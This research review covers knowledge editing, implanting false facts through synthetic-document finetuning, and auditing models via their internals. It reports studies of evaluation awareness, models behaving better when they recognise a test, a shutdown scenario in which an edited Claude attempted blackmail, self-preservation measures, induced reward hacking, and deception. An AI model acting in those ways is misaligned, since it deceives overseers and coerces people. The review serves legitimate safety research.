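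In GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, edited with ROME and MEMIT, gradient similarity correlated with success on related facts from RippleEdits, with a correlation of up to 0.85. It also helps to explain three kinds of failure. Suppose an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen:

- **Negation:** as in the last section, the model gives the edited answer, "Syria", even after "is not a citizen of". The gradients for the statement and its negation are very similar, which may be why.
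- **Repeating the edited answer:** asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the model may say "Syria". That answer's gradient is closer to the edited fact's than the gradient for "Arabic" is.
- **Other languages:** in the bilingual model Baichuan, English and Chinese versions of a fact had similarities near zero, and edits in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other.

The negation failure comes from high gradient similarity, although the paper's summary attributes all three failures to low similarity. The correlation of 0.85 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The results form two clusters, which Qin's team think are successful and failed edits, so some of the correlation may reflect whether the edit worked at all. For facts that should have stayed the same, they found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the answer's probability. If edits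 spread to whatever shares the same weights, we would expect similarity to predict these unwanted changes too. Qin's team say they have shown a correlation, not a cause, and they don't test a remedy.

### One edit that distorts a whole ring

A related explanation concerns how the model arranges entities internally. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 invented entities, placed on a ring in three different random orders. For each order, the model learned which entity lies one, two, three or four steps away in either direction, for 24 relations in all. It recalled between 94 and 99 percent of these facts and could combine relations in ways absent from training. Its internal states formed matching rings.

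The researchers then used ROME to change a single fact, such as which entity comes one step after entity 1. The further the new answer was from the old one on the ring, the more damage the edit did. The table shows the effect on one of the orders the edit was supposed to leave unchanged.

| Steps between old and new answer | Change in recall, percentage points | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.80 |
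| 2 | −66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.28 |

To measure distortion, they listed the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit, in matrices *D*₀ and *D*₁:

distortion = ‖*D*₁ − *D*₀‖ ÷ ‖*D*₀‖

Projections of the states showed the ring breaking up as distortion increased, which the researchers call representation shattering. Even edits that corrected the model's own mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points. Across these corrections, distortion accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy. When the researchers varied the length of the edit, distortion and lost accuracy changed together, which they regard as strong evidence of a causal link, though not proof.

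This is an extreme case because one edited matrix affects a large share of the computation in a two-layer model. The false edits also contradict the model's other relations, so no arrangement of the ring can fit all the facts.

Nishi and colleagues found a milder version in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to the order of the months, such as that August comes eight months after January. As the false answers moved further from the truth, the ring of months became more distorted and accuracy on a general reasoning test gradually fell. The distorted ring might not have caused the drop in accuracy, though, because in the arithmetic experiments a closely related Llama model answered month questions by ordinary addition rather than by stepping around a ring.

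### The editing method or the stored facts?

Most of these explanations are compatible. The timing account and Shi's account both require the right bridge entity to be present while the model looks up the second fact. ROME's edits to second facts fail because the edited layer comes too early, while fine-tuning often fails because it changes the answer without changing the bridge. Gradient similarity and shattering both rely on the fact that many pieces of knowledge share weights, and they explain misplaced or harmful effects better than missing ones. None of these studies tested all four explanations on the same edits, so their relative importance is unknown.

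CaKE and Shi disagree about what the model lacks. CaKE trains the model to reason with the new fact, whereas Shi holds that the model can already do this if the fact is in the right form. The patching results and CaKE's low score on bridge questions favour Shi's view.

Shi's results also roughly separate failures caused by the editing method from failures caused by the model. Of the bridge questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer with its original facts, it still answered 37 percent after plain fine-tuning, 32 percent after CaKE and 81 percent after LEGIBLE. The model had the necessary ability before the edit, so the method caused most of the failures on these questions.

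But the unedited model got only 54 percent of all these questions right, so the way it stores facts is also part of the problem. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a clearer example that involves no editing. Models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for people in a held-out group, they almost always failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

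Better methods of writing facts into a model can also repair some of this. Shi used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5-7B on facts it already knew. Its accuracy on questions that combined these with other known facts rose from 75 to 89 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57 percent. The original training had evidently stored some facts in a form that the model could recite but not combine with others. An editing method that copies this form will reproduce the problem, even if it puts the new fact exactly where the old one was.

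## Can training implant a false fact more coherently than editing?

Weight edits usually start from a single sentence. But a model learns most of what it knows from many documents that state a fact, apply it or take it for granted. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) imitates this by training a model on thousands of generated documents that treat a false claim as true. If the trained model then behaves coherently, language models can absorb a changed fact, and many of the failures in the last two sections come from the editing methods.

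### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, applied SDF to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one fact at a time:

1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, think up ideas for each type, write the documents and revise them once. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
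3. Put a short tag at the start of each document and add 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model doesn't learn to produce the tag, only what follows it, which makes it less likely to bring up the subject when the tag is absent.
4. Finetune the model to predict the next token of this text. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts small added matrices called low-rank adapters.

The universe context can also specify details that a single-sentence edit leaves open, such as whether the length of a year would change if gravity followed an inverse-cube law.

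The team implanted 24 facts in four classes:

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Events before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | The United States never imposed the tariffs it announced in April 2025 |

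They compared SDF with prompting and with AlphaEdit. For prompting, they used the most effective of 20 system prompts that Anthropic's Claude wrote to convince the model of the fact. For AlphaEdit, they turned each clause of the universe context into a separate edit. They compared the methods on three measures of what they call belief depth: generality, robustness and similarity to real knowledge inside the model.

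| Measure | Fact in the prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | High, except for egregious facts | Low | High, except for egregious facts |
| Robustness | Falls sharply under challenge | Low | High, except for some egregious facts |
| Similarity, by a standard truth probe | High for most facts | Low | High, except for the most egregious facts |

False facts about events after the model's training cutoff are the easiest to implant, because nothing in its training data contradicts them. The unedited model often favoured the false versions already.

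### Using the fact in other tasks

To measure generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that depend on the false fact without asking about it. One such fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several guesses, in which the temperature matters only because it affects how long ovens last. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one.

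Facts implanted by SDF also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English. The weight edits in Baichuan mostly didn't carry over between languages.

The transcripts are a reason for some caution about the scores. Another false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. The team asked for an estimate of the tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model used invented research on Fibonacci trading to explain why such programmes had grown, and estimated 66 million dollars. With the fact in its prompt, the model also mentioned the theory but estimated 23 million. AlphaEdit's model didn't mention the theory and estimated 23.4 million. So a model can cite a false fact in an estimate without it changing the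 result much.

The judge also discarded ambiguous answers, which for Fermi estimates included any that mentioned neither version of the fact. A model that used the false version in one estimate out of ten and neither version in the others would therefore score 100 percent. The scores for estimates measure how often a model uses the false version when it uses either one, but not how often it misses a consequence of the false fact.

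### Holding up under challenge

Prompting matched SDF on many of the generality tests but did much worse on robustness. In one robustness test, Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. The SDF model still said that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent, when in fact 59 percent of voters had rejected it. The prompted model rejected the claim, and the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the real outcome.

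They then had Claude argue against the false fact over four turns. The SDF model defended the Kansas result with details from its universe context, such as high turnout in rural counties, while the prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic". This was a fairly weak challenge, because Claude mostly argued that such a narrow win couldn't have changed the law so quickly, and didn't tell the SDF model the real result.

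Specific evidence had a larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true version, SDF models often gave up the false one. In the reverse test, the unedited model received search results that supported the false version, and for most types of fact it changed its answer about as often as the SDF models did. This suggests that most implanted facts are about as vulnerable to contrary evidence as real ones.

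Extra reasoning made little difference. The team implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. The model switched from one version of a fact to the other in at most 10 percent of cases. The team suggests that current training may not teach models to question facts they already accept.

An SDF model might still be playing a role instead of treating the claim as true. To test this, the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that each false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, it also used the false fact much less often than SDF models did in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, so simple pretence doesn't explain those results. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) nevertheless points out that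 role-play remains a concern with SDF, and that checking an implanted belief is about as hard as checking any other.

### Do implanted facts look like real knowledge?

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects. They counted an implanted fact as a success only if the probe classified the false version as true and the original version as false. Most SDF facts passed, but so did most facts given only in the prompt. Since the prompted models stopped asserting many of those facts when challenged, passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

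In a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they hadn't trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true statements from false ones, then tested it on the remaining subject. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. The exceptions were all five events after the cutoff and three of the five before it, which it couldn't distinguish from real knowledge.

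The probe may have detected the style of the documents instead of their falsity. Some of the features it relied on respond to things being normal or conventional, and the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web text. Even if a probe can tell an implanted fact from a real one, the model doesn't necessarily treat the implanted fact as false.

### Gravity that depends on the question

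If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, doubling the distance between two objects would divide the force by eight instead of four. After SDF, the model used this law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked what was wrong with a text that stated the law, the model identified the law as false.

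The training had added a second law of gravity without removing the first, and the type of question determined which one the model used. As with Claude's line lengths, using only one kind of test would have made the change look complete.

Asking what is wrong with a text implies that it contains a mistake, which could lead any model to reject it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Kansas model's response to the same request still stated that the amendment had passed. Its only objection was a muddled one about the abortion ban that followed. The main difference seems to be how plausible the claim was before training. The probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation in SDF's success on most tests.

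Egregious facts also need more varied training documents. One was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment, which makes most code reviewers skip what follows. When the team used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the same amount of training, agreement with this claim fell from 80 to 50 percent. This change affected the more plausible facts much less.

### One model for any fact in the prompt

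SDF requires a new training run for every fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that accepts any fact placed inside a tag in its prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. Each training example puts a fact in the tag and follows it with a document that treats the fact as true. They trained the model on many facts and tested it on facts that weren't in its training.

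An answer counted as belief only if it used the fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning cited the prompt as the source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 9 percent before training, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The trained model came close to ordinary SDF models on causal questions and Fermi estimates, except for events after the cutoff. On practical tasks such as debugging code, it cited the prompt much more often than they did.

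The researchers also told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted its answer. The original model maintained the false fact in 0.6 percent of conversations, and the trained model in 47 percent. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, raised this to 55 percent. Ordinary SDF models resisted the same kind of pressure better. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the reward could also teach a model to hide where it got the fact. The method may not carry over well to larger models either. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model used the facts about 90 percent of the time, but used them without citing the prompt no more than 20 percent of the time.

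They then used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" among the ten tokens it ranked highest. Just after a false fact in the tag, the average count was 0.53 in the original model and 0.01 in the trained one, about the same as for true facts. This could mean the trained model no longer registers the fact as false. But training also reduced the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model may have become less likely to assess statements in its prompt. Before the reinforcement learning, the count didn't predict which facts the model would maintain under pressure.

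A model can have a high belief rate and still give an inconsistent account. In one test, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user pointed out that Apple's own history puts its founding in Cupertino in 1976. A trained OLMo-2-7B model's answer attributed the confusion to an invented rebranding in 2006. The same answer dated the company's logo to 1977, before the supposed founding, and described it as being for "the original Apple Computer". The judge counted this answer as belief in the false fact.

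### Effects on everything else

SDF can also affect answers on other subjects. After training on false trial results for the drug Relyvrio, a model mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. The tag and the ordinary web pages made this less common but didn't eliminate it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which researchers can use to identify the subject.

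Sutradhar and Roger found broader damage when they asked models whether people, places and things were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B rated invented names, such as the mineral "orrenite", 0.8 percent likely to be real on average. After ordinary SDF on a single fact, this rose to 34 percent, compared with 12 percent for the prompt-conditioned model. Models still recognised real things as real. Their SDF recipe used 10,000 documents per fact and differed from Slocum and colleagues' recipe, so the size of the effect may be different with the latter.

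### A wider change or better documents?

SDF might do better than AlphaEdit because a coherent change has to involve many parameters. AlphaEdit changed the weights of one layer, while fine-tuning can change much more of the model. But changing more of the model isn't enough, since ordinary fine-tuning in the TAXI experiments taught the model new categories without the properties that go with them.

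The change doesn't have to be complex either. Slocum and colleagues usually used rank-64 adapters, but rank-1 adapters also implanted facts well when trained on the documents ten times instead of once. Developers usually attach such adapters to many layers, so this doesn't show that changing a single layer would work.

The other explanation is that the documents state the consequences in advance. If one discusses how quickly ovens wear out at 450°F, a good answer about bakery maintenance may be partly recall. The best evidence for this is an experiment that kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many prompts the team used to generate them. With only one prompt, the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Greater variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact elsewhere. However, varied documents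 cover more consequences and also present the fact in more contexts, so the experiment can't show which of these matters.

Part of SDF's advantage over AlphaEdit is also that it can use a whole story. AlphaEdit links a short subject to a short object, as in "The capital of France is Rome", which makes it less suited to the claims in the universe contexts, such as a narrow vote on a particular amendment in a particular state. The model couldn't connect separate edits that had too little context, and edits with too much context attached the new information to the surrounding words as well as to the subject. Adding more rewordings of each claim didn't help consistently.

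Training on documents can also change behaviour that the documents discuss but don't demonstrate. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in how its tasks are scored, but gave no examples of it doing so. In these preliminary experiments, the training could make models exploit such flaws more or less often.

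Prompt-conditioned SDF is stronger evidence against both explanations in their simplest form. The model had seen no documents about the test facts, and no weights were changed for any particular fact, yet it used many of those facts in causal questions and estimates. A model given the fact in a well-written system prompt did the same. Evidently, a capable model can work out many of a fact's consequences once the fact is available to it. This fits Shi's finding that edited models could answer bridge questions when they had the right entity. Training on documents about the fact itself seems to matter more for robustness, where SDF had its clearest advantage over both kinds of prompting.

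## What does this imply for overseeing AI through its internals?

Auditors with access to a model's internals can read what it represents, test what it would do if it represented something else, or correct it. These uses need different amounts of coherence.

| Use | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Does the model recognise this prompt as a test? | An accurate reading. Nothing changes, so there is no edit to be coherent |
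| Testing | What would the model do if it took the test for real use? | An edited model that behaves as the unedited one would in real use, throughout the task |
| Correcting | Make the model report a medical emergency it has missed | A change in the cases that were wrong, and none in the others |

Testing is the most demanding use because an auditor who edits a model to find out how it would behave in deployment has no right answer to compare the result with. A developer correcting a model, by contrast, can check the result against known cases.

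### Reading whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results overstate its safety. Companies usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but recognition can increase while such remarks become rarer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent.

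Reading a model's internals might reveal when it recognises a test without saying so, but researchers need known cases to check the reading against. Donnelly's team created some by using SDF to teach Qwen3.5-27B to put "§" in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. Further training stopped it from discussing tests or the sign in most of its reasoning. The team then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using methods built on the original model.

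Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case with the sign above a random case without it, where 0.5 is chance. Across four benchmarks, the best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.66. The best score from the Jacobian lens was 0.72, and the best from an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, was 0.63. Since these are the best of many attempts, a method chosen in advance would probably do worse.

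The sign is an imperfect label, though. It tended to appear with exam-like cues such as multiple-choice formats, but it appeared in only 5 percent of answers to the harmful requests in the safety benchmark HarmBench. The original model had more often identified those requests as possible tests of its intentions, so some of the errors attributed to the methods may come from the label.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a better result for the lens. Gurnee and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.6's states by how strongly the words "fictional" and "simulation" appeared, compared with unrelated words. The score predicted, with an AUC of 0.85, which states a second interpretability method had flagged as showing awareness of a test. This shows that the two methods agree, but both could be wrong. The score also fell in all eleven sets of tests when researchers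 rewrote the prompts to look like real use, which is more informative than that agreement. But only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude. The team doesn't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, partly because a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space.

### Removing the recognition of a test

Auditors can test whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that recognition. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where the model has access to a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. As the model read the prompt, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". They chose about 30 tokens that signal an artificial situation, such as "scenario", "mock" and "simulation",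 and removed those tokens' directions from the middle layers at every position.

The model ran 180 times with the edit and 180 times without it. In its reasoning, it called the scenario a test in 71 percent of the unedited runs and 3 percent of the edited ones. It attempted blackmail in 13 edited runs and no unedited ones. If the edit made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the edited half would be about 1 in 10,000. The runs weren't fully independent, though, because they came from only six prompts. In most edited runs the model still refused, often because it considered blackmail wrong whatever its situation.

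This is good evidence that the removed directions affect the refusals, but it doesn't mean the model would attempt blackmail 7 percent of the time in deployment. The directions have other uses. In another example from the same paper, the lens showed "fake", "false" and "fraud" when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, which it then ignored. A deployed model needs such concepts to judge whether an email is genuine. Removing them may make the model less able to doubt anything, without making it believe it is in real use.

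Comparison with unedited runs also can't distinguish the effect of losing these concepts from that of general disturbance. Removing the same number of unrelated directions as a control would help. Such controls matter because *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports a replication in a large open-weight model where unrelated vectors could match those designed to suppress evaluation awareness. *SteerCheck* (2026) treats this as a general problem and examines which controls researchers need before they attribute a change in behaviour to a labelled direction.

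Fewer remarks about tests don't prove that a model has stopped recognising them, either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled the models' reasoning until they detected no remarks about tests. The gap in type-hint use between tests and deployment was still 7.0 percentage points in their main model and 65.3 in a smaller one.

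Researchers can also use models like these to check an edit, because they know how the model should behave in deployment. *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, by Hua, Qin and colleagues, introduced the approach. According to Donnelly and colleagues, that team trained a model to write type hints in tests but not in deployment, and to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering the model towards deployment reduced the type hints, so the edit moved its behaviour towards a known target, which the blackmail experiment couldn't show. But type hints are a single implanted habit, and an edit that removes them may not reproduce everything else a model does differently outside a test.

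### "Not a test" and "deployment" are different states

Donnelly and colleagues compared several ways of changing what their model believes about its situation. They added a statement to the prompt or steered the activations with a vector from Hua's team. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that contained the sign.

| Type of prompt | No statement | "Not an evaluation" | "Deployment" | Steering towards deployment |
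|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| Real user requests (WildChat) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

Telling the model that it was in deployment had little effect when the prompt was an exam question, perhaps because people can test deployed models too. Steering worked well when the prompt gave few signs of a test but poorly when the signs were obvious, so it would help an auditor least on the most artificial tests.

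Models also show different kinds of evaluation awareness. Zhuang and Aranguri gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, 500 times each. When the model wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing its abilities, it complied 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when it wrote that the user was testing its safety. Steering away from evaluation awareness changed the mix of the remaining remarks about being tested. The share about abilities fell from 29 to 19 percent and the share about safety from 44 to 38 percent, while unspecific remarks rose from 19 to 42 percent. Two edits that suppress the same share of remarks could therefore lead to different behaviour. The researchers also inserted such remarks into reasoning that lacked them, but the paper contradicts itself about which kind increased compliance, so that experiment doesn't settle whether the remarks cause the difference.

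*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect on behaviour also varies between models and tasks. Steering towards test awareness made models more likely to carry out hypothetical harmful tasks. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing test awareness hardly changed a measure of self-preservation, while increasing awareness lowered the measure from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. The unedited model's reasoning contained words about tests only 0.8 percent of the time, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

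Steering can also change what a model says about being in a test without using whatever normally determines it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found directions in six open models that separated test prompts from real conversations. A prompt's position along these directions predicted the models' remarks about tests only slightly better than random directions did. Yet in the models they steered, pushing the internal state towards the test side produced more such remarks.

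### A hazard that a probe can read and an edit can't fix

Correction is easier to judge because researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of these, or 45 percent, but a linear probe on its internal states separated hazardous messages from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.98. The team then tried to use the models' internal information to correct the missed cases.

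| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching in Qwen | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering in Qwen, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering in Qwen, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

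Steerling-8B computes its answers through thousands of named medical concepts that researchers can set by hand. Setting random concepts worked at least as well as setting the relevant ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model. In Qwen, steering added the average difference between the model's states on detected and missed hazards. At strength 1, it corrected fewer cases than a random direction, which corrected 7. At strength 10, it produced a clear net gain but left 60 of the 79 missed hazards undetected.

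The dataset's design weakens Basu and colleagues' conclusion that the model has near-perfect knowledge it doesn't act on. Physicians wrote half of the messages, and that half contained 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real patient messages and mostly harmless. A probe that detected only a message's source would have an AUC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues also subtract the 45 percent detection rate from the AUC to get a "53-percentage-point gap", but these are different measures. The sparse autoencoder's failure is also weak evidence, since its edit changed no answers.

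The study shows that an accurate probe isn't enough to make a correction possible, at least with these methods. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic result, in which a probe could decode a quotient that the model's answer didn't depend on.

### A constraint that a model represents but doesn't use

When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, most leading models said to walk, overlooking that the car has to be there. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied such questions in 100 scenarios. They wrote four versions of each: one with the hidden constraint, one in which it no longer applied, one that stated it outright, and one with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The second version is an important control, because a model that always gives the cautious answer would otherwise seem to understand the constraint.

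A linear probe detected whether the constraint applied with 94.5 percent accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied the state at the last token from the version that stated the constraint into the version that left it implicit. They measured how much this changed the log-probability of the right answer relative to the tempting wrong one.

| Model | Change when the constraint applied |
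|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +6.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.07 |

A change of 6.4 multiplies the odds by about 600. In Qwen, the same patch changed the score by only −0.84 when the constraint didn't apply, so it was fairly selective. In GPT-OSS the patch had no effect, although the probe was accurate. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS encodes the constraint but doesn't use it in the decision. The probe may also have detected differences in wording, since removing a constraint means changing the text.

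The repair in Qwen needs a prompt that already states the constraint. It therefore helps to locate the failure, but a developer who knew the constraint could just include it in the prompt. General instructions did worse when researchers tried four prompting strategies in ten models, such as asking the model to list preconditions first. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points on average when the constraint applied, but the models became much more likely to give the cautious answer when it didn't apply.

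### Changing what a model represents by training what it would say

Training can succeed where direct edits fail. Gurnee and colleagues tested, on Claude Haiku 4.5, a method they call counterfactual reflection training. It relies on their finding that the J-space holds concepts the model could put into words. If so, training a model to mention honesty when someone interrupts it should make it represent honesty even when nobody interrupts.

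1. Take 10,000 tasks, let the model start on each, and stop it at a random point.
2. Add a question that asks it to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Generate a reflection based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. Remove the principles from the prompt and train the model to write the reflection. The training doesn't reward or demonstrate any change in how it does the task.

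The team then tested the model without asking it to reflect. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Before the model answered, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also appeared more often in the lens.

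To find out whether those representations caused the improvement, the researchers removed the matching directions from both the trained and the untrained model.

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, directions removed | Trained | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Running the same edit on the untrained model is a valuable control. In the first test, the edit had no effect on the untrained model but nearly cancelled the benefit of training in the trained one, which is strong evidence that the benefit depended on the edited representations. In the second test, the edit made both models more deceptive and narrowed the gap between them only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement from training must have come from something else.

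This is a correction in a different sense from the clinical one, because it strengthened a general tendency instead of fixing particular errors, and it changed the weights. But it is evidence that people can use an account of a model's internals to find a way to improve its behaviour in situations the training didn't directly target. The experiment covers one model and two kinds of dishonesty, so we don't know how far the effect extends.

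### Predicting what an edit will do

An overseer has to predict an edit's effects before relying on it. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) separates the estimate of a model's state or of an edit's effect from the decision based on it, and shows that a better estimate doesn't always lead to a better decision.

An estimate used to control a model needs to be right only for states that the permitted edits can reach. Suppose the property of interest is 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ + 3*h*₃, but the estimate is 2*h*₁ + *h*₂. If *h*₃ starts at 0 and the edits change only *h*₁ and *h*₂, the estimate is exact despite the missing term. If each edit also raises *h*₃ by 0.1, the error grows by 0.3 with each edit, and the estimate can meet the controller's target while the true value is far from it. In twelve small transformers, predictions from a formula based on such mismatches had a correlation of 0.95 with the final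 error.

Erramilli also compared methods for choosing which components to switch off in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B. Methods that accounted for interactions between pairs of components predicted the effects better but didn't always choose better edits. Training an estimator to predict the loss from each possible action reduced the loss from the chosen actions by 18.5 percent in GPT-2 and 8.9 percent in Qwen, compared with predicting average effects. In a separate task, a monitor that identified policy violations perfectly still allocated a limited number of interventions poorly because it didn't account for how much harm each violation would do.

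A related mistake is to judge an edited state by how closely it resembles the intended one. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge who was at fault in everyday disputes, sometimes adding a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 62.5 percent with the suggestion, but the researchers found that only 113 of 500 responses acknowledged it.

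To study this influence, the team kept a response fixed and compared the model's probabilities for each next word with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small network to edit the middle-layer states so that one set of probabilities would turn into the other:

recovery = 1 − (difference left after the edit ÷ original difference)

In the DeepSeek model, training the edit on the probabilities gave a recovery of 47.8 percent. Training it to reproduce the other prompt's internal states brought the states closer to the target but gave a recovery of only 20.4 percent. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, matching the states could leave the probabilities further from the target than making no edit. Keeping an edited state close to natural ones may still prevent some failures, but it doesn't replace checking behaviour.

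Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the words of the question and through spaces, line breaks and punctuation. An overseer who inspected only the words that seem relevant to the judgement would probably miss it.

### When a narrow edit is enough

The case against relying on edits is strongest when someone wants a guarantee. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly. An edit can activate a dormant pathway in contexts nobody tested, or miss a second representation of the same fact. A claim such as "this model would not blackmail anyone in deployment" covers an open-ended range of situations, so a few successful tests of an edited model can't support it.

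Many decisions are much narrower. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes an activation edit against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model retrieves through a tool. The edit applies only to the tokens of tool results, so it doesn't change the output for prompts that contain none. In one test, attacks succeeded 2.6 percent of the time with the edit and 19.1 percent with a random direction of the same size. The test used only six random directions, too few for conventional statistical significance, and the edit also reduced performance on harmless tasks. But a developer can measure both the drop in successful attacks and the loss of performance, and doesn't need the model to have a coherent belief about who wrote the text.

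These positions are compatible if the evidence suits the decision it is used for. A narrow edit can be good enough when it is used on a limited range of inputs, researchers can check what the right behaviour is, and they test the edit against random edits and on cases it should leave unchanged. Suppressing evaluation awareness doesn't meet those conditions, because auditors use it to predict behaviour they haven't seen. It can still help them find problems. The 13 blackmail attempts are a good reason to build more realistic versions of that scenario and run them on the unedited model. If the edit had produced no attempts, that would have been much weaker evidence of safety, since it might have removed the word "fake" while the model still recognised the test.
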